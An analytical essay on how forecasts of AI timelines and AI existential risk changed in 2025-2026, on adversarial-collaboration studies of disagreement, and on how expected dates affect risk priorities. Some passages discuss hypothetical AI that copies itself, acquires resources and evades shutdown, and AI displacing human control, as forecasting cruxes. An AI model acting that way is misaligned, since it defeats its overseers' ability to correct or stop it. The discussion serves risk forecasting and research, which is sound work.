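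Kokotajlo may have counted some of the evidence twice. Opus 4.6's measured horizon helped shorten his doubling time, and his impression of the same model lowered his requirement. Using the model for both is reasonable if it was more useful than its horizon suggested, but not if he was simply impressed by how well it programmed, which the horizon already captured. The update lists no cut to Lifland's requirement, but he moved his date about as far.

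The August dates hardly differed from April's, although the group had replaced most of its method. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, programmers' speed-up and company revenue each gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

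By November they were forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. With AI at that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than an automated coder, so the forecast moved by more than the difference in dates.

They based the change mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic, and the size of the change depends on how much one trusts that investigation. METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold acceleration, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed in October, and stressed how uncertain this was. Together, the central estimates imply that AI made progress about 1.7 times as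 fast as it would otherwise have been (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The low estimate of acceleration reduces that figure to only 1.08 (1 + 0.8 × 0.1).

According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance, so someone who believes the central estimate has good reason to revise their forecast substantially. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate, though, because the public version of METR's report omits the evidence that rules out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Lifland and colleagues published their new dates within a week. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to affect the main conclusion.

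thezvi thinks that many of the people who moved in November were fixing an earlier failure to update. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. His own view changed only slightly, and he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If he is right, the jump in November overstates how much people learned that month. But METR was a more independent source than Anthropic, so it was reasonable to give its estimate more weight.

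### Greenblatt after GPT-5

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast of when AI could fully automate AI research to later dates. He lowered the probabilities he had given at the start of the year from 25% to 15% for the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% for the start of 2033.

Greenblatt revised his forecast because an advance he had thought quite possible did not happen. Companies had greatly expanded training in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. He thought this might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two. In Redwood Research's account of the update, he wrote that automation within three years now looked about half as likely. This matches the change in his odds for 2029, from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, which means he treated the evidence as roughly half as likely if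 automation was coming that soon as if it was not.

He lowered his probability of automation before 2029 by ten percentage points. Five of those points went to the period between 2029 and 2033, which rose from 25% to 30%, and the other five went to 2033 or later. Progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, which made him less worried that AI was about to level off and gave him a reason to expect automation sooner, but he thought the missing jump mattered more.

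By April 2026 Greenblatt's median was around early 2031, about two years earlier than before. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked why it had moved so much, since extending METR's latest trend brought the one-month horizon forward by only about six months. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress in general, more help from AI in research, and an earlier start to the period in which horizon doublings get easier. By the commenter's calculation, perhaps a quarter of the change came directly from the measured trend, and the rest from his expectations beyond it.

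He first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but after thinking more carefully he found that they were close to Lifland's and that his timeline was slightly later than he had said. He acknowledged that his views were not very stable on reflection. Few forecasters report such instability, but it probably affects most of them. If a forecaster's date can shift just from further thought, a shift of a few months between two interviews may mean nothing.

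### Hassabis, Todd and the sceptics

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, lengthened and then shortened his AGI timeline, as the forecasters did. In early 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away. In December his estimate was five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide links his growing confidence to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Hassabis also acknowledged that he had used urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, so his statements are weaker evidence of his private estimate than a probability would be.

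In 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours did not move his timeline to later dates, and he has since graded his own forecasts. In Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he recalls predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated the proof.

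Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes in his method. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also misread the early part of an S-shaped curve, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. Progress in the same year was faster than Todd had forecast but slower than Greenblatt had thought possible.

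Critics of AI have shortened their forecasts too. 80,000 Hours cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun once thought an AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it came at all, but now expect one in about ten years. They still disagree with the AI companies about how to build it.

In November 2026, while Kokotajlo's group was moving its dates earlier, Ramez Naam argued that forecasters should revise their forecasts towards slower progress, because AI was managing much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than the extrapolations predicted. The two sides looked at different companies, and Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. They also measured different things, since METR's estimate relies on an index made up mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers,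 while Naam looked at ordinary research work. Both could be right if AI is improving quickly on checkable tasks and slowly on the rest, in which case the date of advanced AI depends on how much of AI research is checkable.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Individual records are detailed, but the people who keep them are unusually interested in AI timing. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to follow a wider group. It surveys the panel roughly every month, asks for numerical forecasts and the reasons behind them, and plans to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first long report on the project, describes its purpose as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI and why.

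LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts disagreed widely about AI, but their professions explained almost none of this disagreement. Economists, for example, were no more sceptical than people who worked in the industry.

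In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first. It asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels, and the institute calculated the average level that each answer implied. It then compared the two answers from each person who had responded both times, a group that included 264 experts and superforecasters.

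| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the rise, but the rise was small. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If everyone had just guessed again at a vague question, about as many would have moved up as down, so the gap between 15% and 11% is only modest evidence of a common shift. The most popular answers changed more. The share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8.

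The small change in the panel's forecasts does not contradict the large revisions by Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, because whether AI automates research in 2028 or 2031 may make little difference to its importance by 2040. The institute's report gives no earlier figure for the panel's median AGI date, so the matched comparison cannot show whether that date changed. The survey also closed before METR's investigation of Anthropic.

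Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, found that most of its forecasts that he checked had been too slow, with the superforecasters and the public doing worst.

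The institute's framing of another question drew sharp criticism. The first survey offered only three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and could plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. A critic objected that this was close to AGI, and that people who expected less had no suitable option. One of the report's writers replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, so anyone expecting less could choose "slow". He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

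The more serious problem was how the institute reported the answers. It had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, then presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The two can be quite different. Suppose Ruth is certain that progress will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and that 40% of the panel will call it rapid. She would answer 40%, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". After the critic and titotal pointed this out, the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but the result is less useful because nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from it.

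The matched comparison avoids this problem because the question about importance asked for probabilities directly. The question was also the same both times, so a flaw in its wording should affect the change in the probabilities less than the probabilities themselves.

Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, later objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's description of them as "bullish" about how soon AI would beat the institute's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report was much more nuanced than the blog post. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its advice to read the full report is sound. According to the institute's account, the ninth survey turned to catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy.

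### The Metaculus medians

The Metaculus forecast moved much further than the expert panel's. At the start of 2025, its median date for the harder "general AI" question was July 2031. A year later it was November 2033, and by October 2026 it was November 2030.

A median like Ruth's moves 12 months later after each year without AGI, which explains part of the delay in 2025. The Metaculus median moved 28 months later, so the expected wait grew by 16 months, from about six and a half years to almost eight. In 2026 the median moved earlier, and the expected wait fell to about four years.

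Over the 21 months, the site's median forecast made two large shifts, one 28 months later and the other 36 months earlier, for a net change of eight months earlier. The median doesn't show how many users changed their minds, since newcomers may have brought different views.

### Evidence and mood

Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, has tried to explain both shifts. In January 2026 he explained why people had made their forecasts later during 2025. Early that year, new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better at mathematics and programming. Many people hoped this skill would spread to messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also worked out that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. This is expensive, and companies could not keep increasing the thinking time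 at the same rate.

Some of these reasonable grounds for expecting slower progress did not last. By July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) had partly withdrawn the point about cost, after an analysis by Redwood Research found that AI's cost stayed at about 3% of a person's even as the tasks grew longer. He had also told listeners in January that he wasn't confident in his explanation, because companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

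He finished his January account just as opinion reversed. Programmers using Claude Opus 4.5 that winter found they could leave it to do large projects. The software engineer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. In a February postscript, 80,000 Hours guessed that opinion had overshot in 2025 and was now doing so in the other direction.

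The best evidence that mood influenced forecasts is that the main measure of AI's abilities was much steadier than people's opinions of AI. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks. By Wiblin's reading, it began rising two to three times faster in September 2024 and kept that pace until mid-2026. A slowdown in the index therefore can't explain the pessimism of late 2025. GPT-5 was exactly on the trend, yet the public treated it as a failure.

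But a steady trend can still change a reasonable person's mind. Greenblatt had thought a jump quite possible, so a year without one was evidence for later dates. Todd had half expected the pace to drop back, so the same year should have moved him towards earlier dates. Agents may also have crossed the threshold of being worth using, as 80,000 Hours suggests. That would be evidence about jobs and revenue, but not about the speed of research.

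In July, Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence and counted five reasons to expect AGI sooner: useful agents had arrived about a year early, revenue had risen sharply, Anthropic reported faster research, Mythos had jumped ahead of the trend, and letting models think for longer was cheaper than he had believed. Time horizons had grown as he expected, and he wasn't sure what to make of an original result in mathematics. The evidence against AGI coming sooner was that AI was still bad at messy work. An AI managing a café in Stockholm had hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

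Wiblin concluded that his dates had moved about one year earlier, which he thought typical of people who followed the subject closely. That is a third as far as the Metaculus median moved between January and October. The comparison is unfair to Metaculus, because Wiblin recorded his estimate before several large advances, but it suggests that when people honestly list their reasons, those reasons may justify a much smaller change than the mood implies. Mood also affected Wiblin's list. One of his five reasons corrected his own earlier mistake, and the rapid growth in revenue partly reflects the usefulness he had already counted.

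The November change has better evidence behind it than the February one. In July, Wiblin had attributed the jump with Mythos to the model's unusual size. He expected a similar jump whenever a company trained a new largest model, but no lasting speed-up in between, because Anthropic's next model had returned to the old pace. He warned that he had only two data points and that another speed-up with the next release would be a big deal. METR then added Anthropic's unreleased models, and thezvi points out that the data no longer fitted a single jump with the old pace before and after it. This was new evidence about the rate of progress itself, which neither the winter's enthusiasm for agents nor the disappointment with GPT-5 had provided. However, it came from one company, and nobody has yet published a comparable investigation of another.

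## What debate does to people's beliefs about AI

Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Wiblin changed their forecasts mostly because of new measurements. Debate by itself changes forecasts much less, at least among people who already know the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough test of this in April and May 2023, after its persuasion tournament had failed to bring superforecasters' and experts' views on AI closer together. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

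*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on a project with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who in the tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of them.

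The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators joined most of the calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

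| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose but their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so at least part of the fall was a response to the news.

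To raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely to appear if one is coming as if it isn't. Few arguments are nearly that strong.

### How the study scored cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, nearly all of which will be settled by 2030, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how high each person should put the risk if it didn't happen.

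In the paper's example of the method, an imaginary participant called Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her possible later estimates, weighted by probability, must average 20%, so she should lower her estimate to 15.7% if it doesn't (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%).

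The value of a question to Alice is how much of her uncertainty she can expect the answer to remove. The published scores match a standard measure of uncertainty,

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p),

with logarithms to base 10. It is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now. After she learns the answer it will be 0.2575 if her estimate rises to 28% and 0.1888 if it falls to 15.7%, an average of 0.2128. The question is therefore worth about 0.0045 to her. If she could learn for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, she would lose all 0.2173 of her uncertainty, so this question is worth about 2% of a perfect answer.

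The value is this small because she would still be very unsure about the catastrophe whether the answer moved her by eight points or by four. The questions that ranked highest for the concerned group were worth about the same to its typical member. Each participant's own best question was worth more, with a median value of 5.3% of a perfect answer for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

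A second score measures whether the answer to a question would bring two people's estimates closer together. Suppose Ruth puts the risk at 1% and Henrik at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so almost all of their disagreement will be gone by 2030, when they know the answer.

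The study found no such crux. The question expected to do most to bring people together was whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

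| Estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.10% | 22.8% |

The groups disagreed about what the finding would mean as well as about how likely it was. If testers did find these abilities, the median sceptic would think the risk ten times higher than before and still be 24 points below the median concerned participant. If they didn't, the concerned group would become only slightly less worried. (The figures are medians of separate answers, so they don't exactly fit together.)

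The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that a much better crux may not exist. Events before 2030 can reveal only so much about the rest of the century, which explains this better than the Institute's own reason, that people who had such a crux would already disagree less. Ruth and Henrik have an almost perfect crux and are still 39 points apart, because they disagree about how likely the growth is. The cruxes might also be more useful in combination, but nobody asked the participants how they would react to several surprises at once.

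To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on AI risk.

### Misunderstanding and near-term expectations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, one being that the groups hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments. At the end of the project, everyone listed the best arguments for both sides. The concerned participants' summary of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics summarised the other side about as well.

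Most members of each group also said they were satisfied with the other group, although some felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation. "Moderate" seems right, because people can list an argument without having thought hard about whether it is true, and the concerned participants spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics.

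Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should have agreed more when they imagined a particular event happening, but any single event explained at most 5% to 10% of the disagreement. They agreed about some of AI's future abilities. On a question about AI's coding ability, the sceptics gave a 70% chance of success and the concerned group 65%. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems, while the concerned group gave it 10%.

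Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it. An economic boom would therefore probably not end this argument. However, the participants spent only about ten minutes on each of these questions, and sometimes objected to the wording more than to the idea behind it.

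### When AI takes over from people

The groups' long-term expectations differed more, though both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

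The sceptics therefore expected people to stay in charge for about 350 years after AI had overtaken them at most mental work. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that many less common tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't yet fully understand this gap. Part of it may come from how the question was worded. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that served them well, or gradually became AIs themselves.

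The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, such as the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of at least one of these outcomes was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. This suggests that they disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it ever would. The survey extended the period and added milder outcomes at the same time, so either change could have brought the groups closer. But the milder outcomes alone probably don't explain it, because the groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

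### Arguments with many steps

The last explanation was that the groups had different general worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents.

The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. Participants considered how their estimates would change if experts chosen by the concerned group agreed that someone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend). The concerned group's median risk estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

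But the sceptics also used a multi-step argument when they said that extinction was unlikely because so many things would have to go wrong. A concerned participant made the opposite argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Counting steps can't settle which of them is right. The groups seem to disagree more about which outcome needs a long argument than about whether to accept long arguments.

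Nobody knows whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts. The sceptics met more of their deadlines and spent longer on each question, so the Forecasting Research Institute wonders whether personality plays a part.

### What public arguments about AI depend on

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to identify the conclusions and premises in what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* had said about AI. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They counted a contradiction as a root disagreement if settling another disagreement would not also remove it.

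| Type of premise | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests disagreed mostly about how the world works and what will happen, and much less about present facts or what would be good. The remaining disagreements were about definitions. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about what will happen. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually enough for people to keep it safe, and thinks a network of good AI systems could limit the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks AI will learn to modify itself and that humanity would get no second chance.

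Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person. The existential risk debate is therefore less of a moral conflict than some other debates about AI.

Across the whole podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so if pessimists do rely on longer arguments, the difference is small.

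The analysis covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their beliefs. Speakers left out premises in about three-quarters of the arguments, and language models had to fill them in. Speakers omitted value judgements more often than any other type of premise, so the models may have missed some conflicts over values. Koçak and colleagues reply that they included the unstated premises, and that months of direct discussion in the adversarial collaboration also pointed to causes and forecasts.

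Participants in the adversarial collaboration expected to remain far apart in their forecasts whatever happened by 2030. Some people hope that new evidence will narrow such disagreements, but this result gives reason to doubt that it will do so before then.

### Waiting for one's peers

Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether, in 2030, the typical superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimates of the risk had halved.

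The groups differed in how much they trusted each other's authorities. The median sceptic would not change their view if the alignment researchers became less worried. The concerned group would change its view somewhat if the superforecasters became more worried, but much less than if the alignment researchers changed their minds.

This could mean that people hold their views on AI partly to fit in with their colleagues. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. The concerned group's answers fit the second explanation better. By their own guesses, the group's median estimate would fall to 6% if the researchers' estimates halved. Someone at 25% who just halved their own estimate to match would go to 12.5%, so participants seem to have imagined that something important had happened.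 But they made these guesses in ten minutes, and conformity could also produce a large change.

A question like this is also less useful than its score suggests. Ruth may learn a lot if the researchers she trusts change their minds, but she still won't know what convinced them. If the researchers are waiting to see what their colleagues think, they may have been convinced only by one another's opinions.

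### People who do change their minds

Debate has more effect on people who are new to the subject. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took audience questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Respondents chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range.

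| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't change theirs more just because they had further to go. This is what we would expect if people respond to arguments they haven't heard before. Kestin and Soares also suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the objections, but only two of the ten changed their estimates, which could easily be chance.

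Social pressure could produce a similar pattern, because people with less settled views may be more inclined to give the answer they think the speaker wants. The survey was anonymous, which should reduce this pressure, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker helped analyse the results. People also reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, and the talk might have changed how much they thought they had known. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted.

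The newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher risk estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a skilled advocate's false argument can also make people more confident, as Velikovsky's writing on ancient history did for Scott Alexander.

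The balance of arguments probably matters too. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written news summary, a survey of about 570 people found that arguments for AI risk raised estimates by an average of only 1.3%. When people saw counterarguments as well, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so a change of a point or two may not mean much.

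Scientists sometimes change their minds in adversarial collaborations too. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One team found that a choice in its own analysis had partly caused the conflict with its opponents.

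Unlike the participants in the AI study, these scholars could run an experiment and look at the results. Even so, none said the results favoured the other side, while five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. If the scholars judged their results fairly, some should have said the other side did better. But Isch and colleagues point out that scholars whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also heard only from people whose projects had finished or nearly finished, so a third may be too high for adversarial collaborations in general.

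### What stable beliefs show

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the lack of convergence raises the question of how much people's beliefs about AI come from explicit arguments. Other possible sources include worldviews that are hard to put into words and motives that have nothing to do with evidence. The study doesn't support the stronger conclusion that people hold these beliefs for no reason.

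Well-informed people would hardly change their forecasts if a debate told them nothing new. Suppose Henrik has studied the main arguments about AI risk and put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. If a friend repeats those arguments, he should stay at 2%, because he has already taken them into account. A stubborn person would also stay at 2%, so an observer who knew only Henrik's two forecasts couldn't tell whether he was well informed or stubborn.

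The organisers chose sceptics from the tournament, so they started with people whom months of earlier arguments had failed to convince. The stability of these sceptics' views is weak evidence about how much the same arguments would affect someone like Ruth, who is still making up her mind.

Other results fit the idea that participants were responding to reasons. Some concerned participants lowered their forecasts in response to new information about how governments reacted to GPT-4. Both groups could also name events that would change their estimates, which they would have had less reason to do if they were simply loyal to a side.

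But being well informed explains only why the gap persisted, not why people who knew the same arguments were at 0.1% and 25% in the first place. By the reasoning behind Aumann's theorem, the groups probably doubted each other's judgement, started from very different assumptions, or both. Those doubts may be reasonable, since neither group has a record of forecasting catastrophes, but they may also come from loyalty to familiar people and ideas.

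A better test will be possible in 2030, when most of the study's questions will have answers. The participants wrote down what they would believe given each answer, so anyone who can reach them could compare those predictions with what they believe then. If alignment researchers have become much less worried by 2030, and a participant who said they would drop to 6% in that case is still at 25%, that will be stronger evidence against reasoned belief than two months of unsuccessful debate.

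## How expected dates affect which risks seem urgent

The sceptics and the concerned forecasters in that project agreed that AI would very probably outperform people at most mental work by 2100, but disagreed about how dangerous that would be. Even so, the date people expect affects how they compare that danger with others and which one they think needs attention now.

### Five judgements about one risk

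Someone who says "I'm worried about AI" may be describing any of five things. Probability is how likely they think a harm is within some period, and severity is how bad they think it would be. Worry is an unpleasant feeling about the harm, which may be out of proportion to its probability and severity. Felt urgency is the sense that somebody has to act soon. Priority is how they rank the risk against everything else that needs their time and money.

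Ruth may be nearly certain that her pension will be too small, and know that this would make her old age miserable, but feel no urgency because she has 25 years to save. The essays she promised to return tomorrow feel urgent, although returning them late would do little harm. She may also worry a great deal about an asteroid but give it no priority because she can do nothing about it.

How soon people need to act on a risk depends on both when they expect it and how long the response takes. Suppose AI will make a school's exams worthless in 2035, and replacing them takes nine years. If the school hasn't started by the beginning of 2027, it is already late. If another threat will arrive in 2028 but takes only a month to deal with, the school can wait to act on it, even though it is much nearer.

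### How a date can reorder risks

Suppose Ruth thinks that advanced AI, if it arrives, has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. She also thinks a pandemic of similar severity has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one such pandemic over ten years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. The AI risk over the same period is 5% of the chance she gives AI of arriving in that time.

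| Chance that advanced AI arrives within ten years | Risk from AI | Risk from a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

If Ruth lowers her estimate of the chance that AI will arrive from 50% to 10%, her estimate of the risk from AI falls from two and a half times the pandemic risk to half of it, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous AI would be. Henrik thinks the chance of catastrophe after arrival is only 0.5%, so he would rank the pandemic higher even if he became certain that AI would arrive next year.

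Some people who write about AI risk suspect that most experts who dismiss it do so mainly because they doubt AGI will come soon enough to be worth thinking about. If those experts came to expect AGI sooner, they could rank the risks completely differently. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were more like Henrik.

The ranking also depends on how far ahead a person looks. Someone might give advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and an 80% chance within thirty. They would then rank AI below the pandemic over ten years (0.5% against 1%) but above it over thirty (4% against 3%). Two people with identical beliefs can therefore disagree about which risk is larger because one is thinking about the next decade and the other about her children's lifetimes.

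The larger risk need not have the higher priority. Suppose that advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 2.5% from AI, compared with 1% from a pandemic. Ruth has some money to give away, and it would remove either a hundredth of the AI risk or a tenth of the pandemic risk. Giving it to AI work would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points, while giving it to pandemic work would lower it by 0.1, so pandemic work is the better use of her money.

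### Planning for a wide range of dates

These calculations use one probability of arrival, but a plan has to allow for AI arriving early, late or not at all. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord wants people to stop arguing about whether timelines are short or long and plan for the whole range. He forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, loosely defining it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

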